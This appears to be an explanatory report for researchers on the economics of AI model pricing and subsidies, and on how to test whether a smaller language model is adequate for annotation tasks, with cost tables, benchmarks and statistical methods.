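Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic lost $1.26 billion from operations on revenue of $33.2 billion. Prices 4% higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought the same number of tokens. The company attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million to a donation charge and to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Price cuts and contractual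 discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, slightly more than the third-quarter loss, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

(Anthropic's headline net loss of $104 billion for the nine months has little to do with token prices. About $94 billion of it reflects the rising value of shares that the company owes to investors under convertible notes and similar contracts, and no cash changed hands.)

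In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar it earned. By the third quarter of 2026, it spent about $0.58. Articles from 2025 about AI companies selling below cost may have been right at the time.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts support the claim that prices fell short of the cost of serving plus training, but they are a year old and cover a different business. OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and it serves a very large number of free users. Subscriptions still brought in more than 65% of its revenue in early 2026, compared with a fifth at Anthropic. Its API prices could therefore cover their share of training even while the company as a whole loses heavily. OpenAI's costs may also look lower than they are, since Microsoft sells it compute below the market rate, according to Axios. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in spending went to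 Microsoft.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. This could push token prices up or down, depending on demand. If demand outgrows capacity, Anthropic will have to buy more expensive short-term compute and may charge more, but if demand falls short, it will have idle chips and a reason to sell tokens cheaply.

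Lack of cash is unlikely to force Anthropic to raise its token prices soon. The company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The sale would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion.

A wider definition of subsidy would count the returns that investors expect on data centres. *AI's Affordability Crisis* cites a Financial Times calculation of the implied return on AI investment from 2025 to 2030. Even with running costs at zero, the return is negative for Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and positive for Amazon. If that proves right, anyone who rents chips, including the hosts of open-weight models, is getting them below their long-run cost.

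### Who pays to train open-weight models

Researchers sometimes choose open-weight models to avoid subsidised prices, but the prices of these models leave out even more of the cost of training. Training Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have cost several hundred million dollars, and Wickham notes that the company's investors, including the Chinese government, paid for it. Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, so stock-market investors now fund them too.

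Moonshot could recover the $300 million from its own API sales. By Wickham's figures, it keeps about $0.88 per million tokens of agent work after serving costs. At that rate it would need to sell about 340 trillion tokens, or a year's use by some 16,000 people who run agents as heavily as Hausfather did. That much use is plausible for a popular model, but customers who rent Kimi K3 from another host may pay Moonshot little or nothing.

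If the funding stops, Moonshot may stop releasing new models, but other companies can keep selling Kimi K3 for about what it costs to serve.

### What a subscription is worth at list price

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on subscription plans until each reached its weekly limit, then priced the tokens at API rates, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. The $200 monthly Claude plan yielded about $8,000 of tokens and the $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000, compared with about $2,000 under the old rule of thumb for a $200 plan. Wickham cites a later SemiAnalysis estimate of $2,000 to $10,000.

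The highest figures are for someone who uses the full allowance every week, which few researchers do. The table applies November list prices to two usage patterns from earlier sections.

| Use in one month | Value at list price | Subscription | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 exchanges about a document each working day, Claude Opus 5.5 | $17 | $20 | 0.9 |
| Hausfather's agent use, Claude Opus 5.5 | $720 | $200 | 3.6 |
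| Claude plan used to its limit, June prices | $8,000 | $200 | 40 |
| ChatGPT plan used to its limit, June prices | $14,000 | $200 | 70 |

A person who only chats about documents gets no discount and would pay slightly less through the API. The discount on Hausfather's use of agents would be about 70%.

A plan can cost less than list price and still make money for the provider. SemiAnalysis assumed in its test that list prices are four times the cost of serving. Hausfather's use would then cost the provider about $180 a month, which is under the $200 fee. *AI's Affordability Crisis* calls that assumption implausible. If list prices are only twice the cost of serving, the same use costs the provider $360 and it loses money. A ChatGPT subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs OpenAI far more than $200 on either assumption. The ratios of 40 and 70 in the table compare two prices, so they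 don't show how much the company loses.

The ceilings have probably fallen since June because list prices have fallen. When SemiAnalysis ran its test, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens for input, $30 for output and $0.50 for cache reads. At Wickham's token mix for agents, $14,000 would have bought about 6.6 billion tokens. The same tokens from GPT-6.2 Sol would now cost about $4,300. The plan gives the user as much as before, but it saves less money compared with the API.

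### Free access for academics

The largest subsidy for researchers is OpenAI's programme for academics. OpenAI is offering 100,000 of them free use of its frontier models through 2027, starting with 10,000 in the summer of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*). The first participants received GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, OpenAI's top model at the time. Each can invite up to four collaborators, and by default OpenAI doesn't train on their data.

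A ChatGPT Pro subscription at $200 a month is worth $3,400 from August 2026 to December 2027, which would come to $340 million for 100,000 people. OpenAI's actual cost should be much lower, because the programme started small and a cheaper plan would have covered most pilot participants. A full year for all 100,000 at the subscription price would equal about 4% of what OpenAI spent on sales and marketing in 2025.

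Constantin links the giveaway to OpenAI's account, published the same week, of how it had cut the cost of running its agents. Cheaper serving makes free access affordable. Free access is also a good way to win customers, since researchers who build their methods around ChatGPT may well pay for it in 2028, and so may their students. Axios compares AI pricing to that of Uber and Amazon, which drew customers in with low prices and raised them later. The offer can still be a good one for a laboratory with no AI budget, which gets a frontier model for over a year. The laboratory needs a plan for January 2028, which falls in the second year of a three-year grant that starts now.

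### Plans that providers have withdrawn

Providers changed the terms of several flat-rate plans in 2026, mostly because agents used far more than the plans allowed for.

In April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool, on their Claude plans and moved those users to pay-as-you-go billing, according to *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026). Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, wrote that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

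In the same month Zitron reported on leaked Microsoft documents about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. According to the documents, the weekly cost of running Copilot had nearly doubled since January, and Microsoft planned to pause new sign-ups for the student and paid individual plans, tighten usage limits, and eventually charge by the token. *AI's Affordability Crisis* reports that Microsoft had moved customers to token-based pricing by June. The student plan was among the first that Microsoft proposed to restrict, which suggests that other academic offers could be restricted too.

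In May, Anthropic changed how it charges businesses. Companies had paid $40 or $200 a month per user with usage included, but now they pay a per-user fee plus a charge for tokens, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. Forrester explains that the flat fee worked only while most people used a small part of what it included, and that scripts and agents can use far more than a person typing. The head of one small company said its spending rose sevenfold on the first day.

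Individual subscriptions at $20, $100 and $200 a month are still available. But a university that buys access for a department may get business terms, so a researcher who tries out a workflow on a personal plan can't assume the institutional price will be similar.

Some companies responded by turning to open-weight and Chinese models, according to *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026). Others limited spending on tokens, including the software company Red Hat, which reportedly allows its developers $300 of tokens a month.

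OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut list prices sharply since March, when Axios quoted the chief executive of an AI company who expected the labs to go public and raise their prices. People who paid by the token faced lower prices in 2026 than forecasts had suggested, but some people on flat plans suddenly had to pay list price.

### How cheap access changes the choice of model

Screening the 20,000 abstracts costs $136 on a frontier model at list price and $1.70 on a small one, so a team that pays by the token could save $134 if it tested the small model and found it good enough. A team on a flat-fee plan pays nothing extra for each request, so it would save nothing by switching, and the test would still take time. The sensible choice for each individual on that plan is to skip the test and use the largest model available, which is how the largest model can become the default.

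Weekly usage limits restore some of the incentive to save the frontier model for hard problems, at least for subscribers who often reach them. Most researchers in OpenAI's pilot were far below the limit, so they lacked this incentive.

Reasoning mode multiplies the screening job's estimated electricity use by five and its list price by about seven, but a subscriber also sees neither of these increases, and so has no reason to turn it off. Someone billed $936 instead of $136 will probably check the settings, even though electricity is a tiny part of either bill.

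Cheap access also leads people to do more work, and that may be why they want it. A team that can afford to read 10,000 papers may learn something it would have missed in a sample of 500. Rebound, the question of whether this extra use cancels the savings from smaller models, belongs with the arguments about which model to use.

A laboratory comes to depend on one company gradually, as it adjusts its prompts to one model, writes scripts around the company's agent tool, trains its students on both, and publishes results that other people will want to reproduce. When the plan ends, the laboratory has to pay list price or move to another model and check its methods again. Five people who each ran agents as heavily as Hausfather did would pay $12,000 a year on $200-a-month plans, and nothing on OpenAI's academic programme. The same tokens would cost about $43,000 a year on Claude Opus 5.5 at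 list price. A laboratory that discovers this in the middle of a grant will probably cut the work, whatever its scientific value.

Subsidies also distort cost comparisons in published work. A paper that reports "we used the model at no cost" reflects its authors' contract, so readers without that contract need the number of tokens used and the list price on a stated date to estimate their own costs.

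### Why prices are a poor guide to energy use

Outsiders often estimate energy use from token prices, because developers publish prices but not energy use per token. Any subsidy, promotion or profit margin then distorts the estimate.

The distortion is easiest to see in the spending method, which estimates emissions at about 0.13 kg of CO₂e per dollar in the Watershed white paper. In late June the screening job cost $18 on GPT-5.6 Luna, which gives 2.4 kg. After the price cut of 30 July it cost $3.60, which gives 0.5 kg, though nothing suggests that the model's electricity use also fell by 80%. Part of the cut may reflect real savings, since OpenAI had just described how it made its agents cheaper to run, but outsiders can't tell how much. For a researcher with free academic access, the method gives zero however many tokens the work takes. For the same job on Claude Fable 5.2 it gives 18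 kg, over ten times the 1.6 kg estimated from token counts.

Couch and Yan and colleagues used list prices only to divide energy between types of token. Their estimates therefore don't depend on the overall price level, but they do assume that the provider earns the same margin on every type. Anthropic charged a tenth of the fresh-input price for cache reads on Fable 5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.1. If the energy of a cache read is inferred from those ratios, the estimate for Hausfather's log falls from about 147 kWh to 74 kWh only because the price changed.

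If a developer charges much more for one of its models than for another over a long period, the more expensive model probably uses more computation, though how much more is uncertain.

### Planning with a shadow price

A *shadow price* is a price that someone uses to make a decision even though they don't pay it. A researcher who uses one can accept a free or discounted plan without basing their choice of model on the discount.

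1. **Count the tokens by type,** as for an energy estimate. If the plan hides them, run a small sample of the work through the API and scale up.
2. **Value them at list price.** Use the current price of the model and write down the date. Do the same for the smallest model that might be adequate.
3. **Recompute at three times the list price.** If the project would no longer fit its budget, it depends on today's prices.
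4. **Keep a tested fallback.** Run a second model on the same checked sample of the work, record its error rate, and save the prompts and settings that it needs. An open-weight model is the safest choice, because no developer can withdraw it.

The factor of three is a judgement, a little above the $2.60 that OpenAI spent for each dollar it earned in 2025, the worst ratio in the published accounts. Anthropic's recent figures would justify a factor close to one. A threefold rise in list prices therefore looks unlikely, but it is a reasonable stress test for a project that will run for several years. One company faced a sevenfold jump when its flat plan ended, so step 2 has to come first.

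| Work | On subscriptions | At list price | At three times list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 20,000 abstracts, Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | no extra charge | $1.70 | $5.10 |
| The same on Claude Fable 5.2 | no extra charge | $136 | $408 |
| The same with 1,000 reasoning tokens per abstract | no extra charge | $936 | $2,808 |
| Five heavy agent users for a year, GPT-6.2 Sol | $12,000 | $22,000 | $65,000 |
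| The same on Claude Opus 5.5 | $12,000 | $43,000 | $130,000 |

The higher price can change a decision even when both models' prices rise by the same factor. Suppose testing the small model on the screening job takes four extra hours at $50 an hour, or $200 in total. The small model saves only $134 at list price, but it saves $403 at three times list price, which more than covers the test. If the team plans several reviews, the test is worth doing even at today's prices.

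For the agent users, having another model to switch to matters more than how much prices might rise. Kimi K3 would cost the five people about $47,000 a year at Moonshot's prices, more than either closed model in the table at list price. But if Anthropic tripled the price of Opus, a laboratory that had already tested Kimi K3 could switch and pay $47,000 instead of $130,000. The price of GPT-6.2 Sol would have to rise about 2.2-fold before Kimi K3 became cheaper. DeepSeek V4 Pro, if it is good enough, would cost about $5,500 a year off-peak.

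This assumes that the price of the open-weight model stays the same. It should stay the same if a closed developer raises its prices to recover training costs, because most hosts don't have those costs. But if chips become scarce, hosts will also pay more for them, and Anthropic's expensive third-quarter compute suggests that shortages are a real possibility. Only a laboratory with its own hardware would avoid that increase.

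The fallback goes out of date, so the laboratory should repeat the test whenever it changes its prompts or the main model. One run on the checked sample usually costs a few dollars at list price.

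## Testing whether a smaller model is adequate for a research task

A laboratory can find out whether a smaller model is good enough by running it on a sample of its own material that people have labelled. On many well-defined tasks, such as sorting texts into a few categories, a smaller model does as well as a frontier model, or nearly as well. The test can mislead, though, because a small sample can't reveal small differences between models, and a model with a high accuracy score can still make errors that bias the study's result.

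### The procedure

1. Decide which errors would change the finding, and set a pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Label a random sample by hand, without looking at any model's answers. Use part of it to write prompts and keep the rest for the test.
3. Try a method that needs no language model, such as a keyword search or a small trained classifier.
4. Test language models from the smallest upwards, and spend the same effort on the prompt for each.
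5. Run every candidate on the same items, and count unusable answers as errors.
6. Stop at the first model that passes, then check it on labelled items that it hasn't seen.
7. Record the model version, the settings and all the scores.

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, recommend starting with the smallest workable open model, mainly because other researchers can then repeat the analysis. They also note that simple tools, such as matching words against a dictionary, sometimes beat language models. However, a comparison has to test the simple method fairly. They cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than conventional numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the conventional methods perform.

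Step 6 includes a second check because every model or prompt that a team tries is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 90 relevant abstracts found out of 100. A model that really finds 85% will pass about one time in ten. If a team tries five such models, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 41%. (It is lower when all five face the same abstracts, because they tend to fail on the same ones.)

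### Which errors matter in the screening example

Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 abstracts are relevant. A model that rejected every abstract would be 90% accurate but useless, so the team needs to measure *recall*, the share of relevant abstracts that the model finds, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of irrelevant ones that it lets through. With 95% recall, the review loses 100 relevant papers without anyone noticing. A 5% false-positive rate lets through 900 irrelevant papers, and someone has to spend a few minutes on each.

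The recall a model needs depends on the review. One missed trial could change the conclusion of a review of a rare side effect. A review that maps the main topics in a field could miss 100 papers at random without harm, but not if most of them came from one country or decade.

### How many abstracts to label

If a small model finds 95 of the 100 relevant abstracts in a test, its recall on the whole job could still be noticeably higher or lower than 95%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion, is

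$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share found, $n$ is the number of relevant abstracts in the test and $z$ is 1.96. For 95 of 100 it runs from 89% to 98%. Out of 2,000 relevant papers, the model might therefore miss as few as 40 or as many as 220.

The test needs 100 relevant abstracts, so if one abstract in ten is relevant, a random sample must contain about 1,000. The table assumes that a person labels two abstracts a minute and costs $50 an hour.

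| Relevant abstracts in the test | Found | 95% interval for recall | Abstracts to label | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 76–99% | 200 | $80 |
| 100 | 95 | 89–98% | 1,000 | $420 |
| 200 | 190 | 91–97% | 2,000 | $830 |
| 500 | 475 | 93–97% | 5,000 | $2,100 |

Finding 95 of 100 relevant items isn't enough for a team to be confident that a model's recall is at least 90%, but finding 190 of 200 is.

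Showing that a larger model does better takes more labels. Suppose a frontier model finds 98 of the same 100 abstracts, including all 95 that the small model found. The models differ on three abstracts, all found only by the frontier model. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in four, as often as three tossed coins all land the same way. The split would have to be at least six to nil to reach the usual 5% threshold.

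For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the test needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

relevant abstracts, where $d$ is the difference in recall and $\psi$ is the share of relevant abstracts that exactly one of the two models finds. For 95% against 98%, $n$ is about 260 if the frontier model finds everything the small one does, and about 590 if their misses are unrelated. A random sample would have to contain between 2,600 and 5,900 abstracts, which is 22 to 49 hours of labelling. A ten-point difference, 85% against 95%, needs only about 80 to 140 relevant abstracts.

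The team can compare two models with less labelling by running both on 5,900 abstracts and labelling only those on which the models disagree, since the rest don't affect the comparison. If they disagree on 5%, that is 295 abstracts, or two and a half hours of work, plus about $40 for the frontier model. This shows which model finds more relevant papers, but not how many both miss.

Most teams only need to know whether the smaller model reaches the score their task requires. If it does, a three-point advantage for the frontier model is irrelevant.

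Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid if you keep labelling until the interval looks narrow enough, according to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), which offers a method that stays valid in that case. Fixing the number of labels in advance is simpler.

### Small and open models on text annotation

In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) tested nine models on 34 classification tasks from political science, such as judging the tone or topic of a text. Every model labeled the same 293 to 500 texts per task. Five open-weight models ran on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory, and the other four ran through paid APIs. Hilbig scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right).

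The best local model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, averaged 0.648, and the best rented one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.668. When Hilbig took the best model of each kind for each task, the rented models led by 0.015 on average, and the local ones won or tied on 9 tasks. The gap shrank to 0.005 on simple tasks (0.740 against 0.735) and grew to 0.05 on tasks with many labels or several outputs per text. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.632 and cost about $4 for all 34 tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.660 and would cost about $71.

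The OpenAI models reasoned at medium effort and had software that forced their answers into the right format, while the local models ran without reasoning and had only a formatting instruction in the prompt. The local models would therefore probably score higher under equal conditions. But no model did very well. An average F1 of 0.65 means many wrong labels, so matching a frontier model on this task doesn't show that a small model is adequate for it.

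In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result for small models. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, then checked whether the models' labels led to the same statistical conclusions as the human labels for 2,361 hypotheses.

| Labels from | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% |
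| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 31% |
| Random labels | 53% |

Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to use the most capable model available. Their results rule out the 1-billion-parameter models, which did little better than random labels, but are weaker evidence against mid-sized models, since an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o. Some of the errors are also less serious than they sound, because error rates were highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where a few changed labels can flip the conclusion. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's small models may well do better than any of them.

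### The Basel humanities benchmark

Research and Infrastructure Support (RISE), a unit at the University of Basel that advises humanities scholars, kept getting the same questions about which model to use, so it turned its answers into a public benchmark (Hindermann, Kasper and colleagues, *From Experiments to Epistemic Practice*, 2026). Each dataset is small and covers one task, with correct answers that people have checked by hand (Hindermann, Marti and colleagues, *The RISE Humanities Data Benchmark*, 2026). The tasks include extracting data from library cards, company lists and medieval manuscripts. By November 2026 there were 13, and RISE had tested more than 100 current models on them.

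| Model | Type | Average score over 13 tasks (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | mid-tier, closed | 90.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | frontier, closed | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | mid-tier, closed | 88.5 |
| Kimi K3 | large, open-weight | 86.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | small, closed | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | small, closed | 68.4 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | open-weight, runs on one card | 64.5 |
| Ministral, 3 billion | small | 47.1 |

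A mid-tier model ties with the frontier models for first place. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same base prices per token, but their scores differ by 14 points. A team that tried only Haiku could wrongly conclude that small models can't do this work.

Average scores are still a poor basis for choosing a model for one task. In October, when the benchmark had twelve datasets, ten different models had or shared the top score on at least one of them. On a set of eighteenth-century newspaper advertisements in Fraktur type, the old and cheap GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.8 at a cost of $0.016, according to RISE, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 at $0.98. On a newer task, drawing a box around each entry in an 1890 address book, 12 of 115 models scored 90 or more and 62 scored below 10. The benchmark lists cost but not energy. Cohen would like benchmarks like this one to add a rough energy estimate,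 so scholars could look up the lowest-impact model for each academic task.

### CHURRO, a small model trained for old handwriting

Some small models do well because their developers trained them for a single task. Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CHURRO*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen model on historical documents. Their collection has 99,491 pages from 155 sources, covering 46 language groups and 22 centuries. They held back 1,170 pages for testing, with 30 printed and 30 handwritten pages for each language group where they had enough.

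Each transcription's score was 100% minus the number of character changes needed to turn it into the correct text, expressed as a percentage of the longer text's length.

| Model | Print | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| CHURRO, 3 billion parameters | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best closed model in the test | 80.9% | 63.6% |
| The same Qwen model before the extra training | 67.8% | 42.9% |

CHURRO beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on 18 of the 21 handwritten language groups and was 15.5 times more cost-effective. In a sample of 50 pages, the original Qwen model produced substantial passages of invented text on 36% of the pages, while CHURRO did so on none.

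There are several reasons for an archivist to test CHURRO before relying on it:

- Semnani and colleagues split the pages at random, so pages from one manuscript could be in both the training set and the test. An unfamiliar collection will probably be harder.
- It does badly where it had little to learn from. The training set contained only six pages of printed Chinese, and CHURRO scored 6.2% there.
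- Its lead over Gemini on English handwriting, 84% against 80%, rests on 30 pages.
- The frontier models are newer now. *METATR* (2026), a later benchmark of text recognition, has Gemini 3 Pro first on handwriting, and the smaller open models in it do much worse on handwriting than on print.

Text with an 84% score has too many wrong characters to quote, but it may be good enough as a first draft for a scholar to correct.

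Training a specialised model can be cheap if a good base model exists. *AI's Never Just One Thing* gives $7,800 as the cost of the last stage of training for VibeThinker, a small coding model from the Chinese company Weibo. Most of the work is collecting labelled examples, and archivists and scholars had already done much of that for CHURRO over the previous two decades.

### How tests go wrong

A model's public benchmark scores may not show whether it is adequate for a particular research task. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Document Arena, a public leaderboard, but 87th of 93 models when RISE tested it on nursing duty rosters. Public scores can also be inflated. Stoltz and colleagues cite evidence that one small Qwen model had memorised parts of a well-known mathematics test. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models that all scored above 60% on a hard general-knowledge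 benchmark and found that any two of them disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions.

The RISE task *Bibliographic Data* has only five page images. Each page has several entries, but they share a typeface and layout, so they provide less evidence than the same number of entries from different books. RISE now prints a sampling margin beside each score and gives models the same rank when the difference between their scores is within that margin.

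A model can score badly because the prompt or software was designed for a different model. Opus 5 did badly on the rosters mainly because it wrapped most of its answers in an extra label that the task hadn't asked for. In the address-book test, Gemini 4 Argon gave coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1,000 instead of in pixels and scored about 1 out of 100. It would have scored about 95 if its answers had been graded on that scale. A few lines of code could fix either problem. If a team spends weeks adjusting a prompt to a frontier model and then gives it unchanged to a small one, the result may depend more on the prompt than on the small model's ability. The team should read twenty of a model's wrong answers before rejecting it.

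Models sometimes return nothing, or a label that isn't on the list. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) points out that software that pulls a label out of free text can turn such a failure into a wrong label without reporting an error. The paper tests a newer kind of small model that can only choose from a fixed list and gives a confidence score with each choice. RISE found that its own software had dropped 173 failed answers, and it now counts them as misses. When Hilbig put ten texts into each prompt for a Gemma model that had handled single texts well, the answers for 72% of the texts in one task were unusable.

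Comparisons between models can mislead when the models are scored on different items. RISE once ranked models on historical business letters by their best run on any of three sets of letters. The top-ranked runs were all on the 25 unsigned letters, which are easier. RISE now ranks every model on all 57 letters.

### Errors that follow a variable under study

A model's labels often go into a further analysis, for example to compare two groups. An overall accuracy score is then not enough, because the result also depends on whose records the errors fall on. Yang and Wang show this with a simulation of 10,000 patients, half of whom receive a new antibiotic. A simulated annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether the patient had a bad reaction. The true rates are about 50% with the new drug and 30% with the old one. (The recorded rates in the table follow from the error rates that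 Yang and Wang chose.)

| Annotator | Accuracy | Reactions recorded, new drug | Reactions recorded, old drug | Difference | Estimated effect (true value 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85% | 50% | 36% | 14 points | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 94% | 37.5% | 30% | 8 points | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 94% | 48.5% | 21% | 27.5 points | 1.43 |

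The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. Random errors make the difference between the groups harder to detect, while errors that depend on the group can shrink, exaggerate or reverse it.

Yang and Wang used eight open-weight models to score essays from a 5,494-pupil trial of a literacy programme. The programme's effect was 0.44 with human scores but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores, and the model that agreed best with the human graders gave one of the smaller estimates. They also relabelled news items from Russian state television. The original study found that officials were mentioned more in good economic news than in bad. Choosing a larger model did not ensure that this result was reproduced. Labels from two of the eight models reversed it, including those from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while labels from the much smaller gpt-oss-20b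 reproduced it.

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) describes a similar problem in coded interviews. The errors of ChatGPT and other models varied with whether the interviewee was a refugee and with the sex of their eldest child, both of which the researchers wanted to study.

#### Correcting the bias with hand labels

A random hand-labelled sample can correct this. The researcher takes the model's average over all $N$ records and adds the average error that people find in a random sample $S$ of $n$ records:

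$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\left(Y_i - \hat Y_i\right)$$

$\hat Y_i$ is the model's label for record $i$ and $Y_i$ is the human one, with 1 for a reaction and 0 for none.

In the example where the annotating model misses a quarter of the reactions to the new drug, experts could check 400 random patients from each group. Among those on the new drug, they should find about 50 missed reactions (12.5% of those checked), which raises the estimated reaction rate from 37.5% to 50%. Among those on the old drug, they should find about one, which brings the estimate to 30%. The difference is then back to 20 points, with a margin of about ±4 points.

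Without the correction, the estimate would be 8 points, which is wrong despite the narrow margin of ±2. The 800 expert labels alone would give an unbiased estimate, but with a margin of ±6.6 points, and narrowing that to ±4 would take about 2,500 expert labels. The model's biased labels are therefore still useful.

*Prediction-powered inference* and *design-based supervised learning* extend this idea to regressions and other analyses. According to *LUCID* (2026), the confidence intervals from prediction-powered inference are valid even when the model's labels are poor, as long as the researcher knows each record's chance of being in the hand-labelled sample. The free packages ppi_py and dsl implement the two methods, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates both packages.

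Baumann and colleagues found that these correction methods brought false positives down to the expected rate but made researchers miss real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. They also found that 100 human labels used alone gave false positives in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. A team that can collect only 100 human labels and is mainly worried about false discoveries may do better to leave the model out of the final analysis.

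*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the collection. A percentage is a poor guide, because the margin of error depends mainly on the number of labels. Labelling 5% of 20,000 abstracts gives 1,000 labels, which is plenty for many purposes, but 5% of 1,000 interviews gives only 50.

Some researchers would like to compare several models with one another instead of using human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to do this if the models' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and certain other variables. That is a strong assumption, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

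#### Rare categories

Rare categories need particular care. If a model finds a share $r$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, and the true rate is $\theta$, the model reports a rate of

$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

If one post in 1,000 contains a threat, and a model finds 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other posts, the measured rate will be almost twice the true rate. The second formula corrects this only if $r$ and $f$ come from a random sample of the same posts, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains, because error rates from a convenient set of easy examples will be wrong.

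### What to record

A reader who wants to judge the choice of model needs:

- the model's exact name, the dates of use and the token counts, as for an energy estimate, along with the provider and, for an open-weight model, the file and its numerical precision;
- the full prompt, the reasoning setting, the limit on output length and any rule for repairing or repeating bad answers;
- how the team drew the labelled sample, who labelled it and how often two people agreed;
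- the scores with their intervals, the share of unusable answers and, where groups matter, the error rates for each group;
- every model and prompt that the team tried, including the ones that failed.

The list of failed attempts matters because the choice of model can produce almost any result. Baumann and colleagues found a combination of model and prompt that gave a statistically significant effect for 94% of hypotheses with no real effect behind them. They advise researchers to register the choice in advance.

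Recording the version isn't always enough, because a closed model can change under the same name, and then nobody can repeat the test. The team should also save the raw answers, as RISE does. Its public dataset held 166,380 requests with their responses at its first release. If the team publishes labelled examples as plain text, future models may train on them and then look better than they are.

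### When testing costs more than it saves

At current list prices, the screening job costs $134 more with a frontier model than with the cheapest small ones, down from $168 in early October. At $50 an hour, that difference pays for 2.7 hours of work, enough to label about 320 abstracts, of which about 32 would be relevant. A proper test with 1,000 labelled abstracts costs three times the difference.

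However, the team needs most of those labels whichever model it uses, because it doesn't know the frontier model's error rate either. The extra work of testing the small model is writing a second prompt, running the test and reading the errors. The model fees are trivial, at about $0.09 per 1,000 abstracts on GPT-6 Luna and $6.80 on Claude Fable 5.2. By March 2026 the Basel team had sent 60,896 requests to 65 models for about $453, according to RISE's *About the data* (2026).

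The extra work pays for itself if

$$q\,k\,S > T$$

where $q$ is the chance that the small model passes, $k$ is the number of times the team will do the job, $S$ is the saving each time and $T$ is the cost of the extra work. With the four extra hours ($200) from the shadow-price example and a 60% chance of passing, the expected saving is $80 per review, so it takes three reviews to cover the test. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per abstract the saving rises to about $924, and one review is enough if the chance of passing is above 22%.

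Energy savings do little to change this. Switching to a smaller model avoids at most the 1.6 kg of CO₂e estimated for the whole job, which is very little for four hours of someone's time. The Green Software Foundation's *Use right-sized and energy-efficient AI models* recommends testing smaller models on representative material, but it lists the effort of testing as a drawback and warns that lower quality can cancel the savings.

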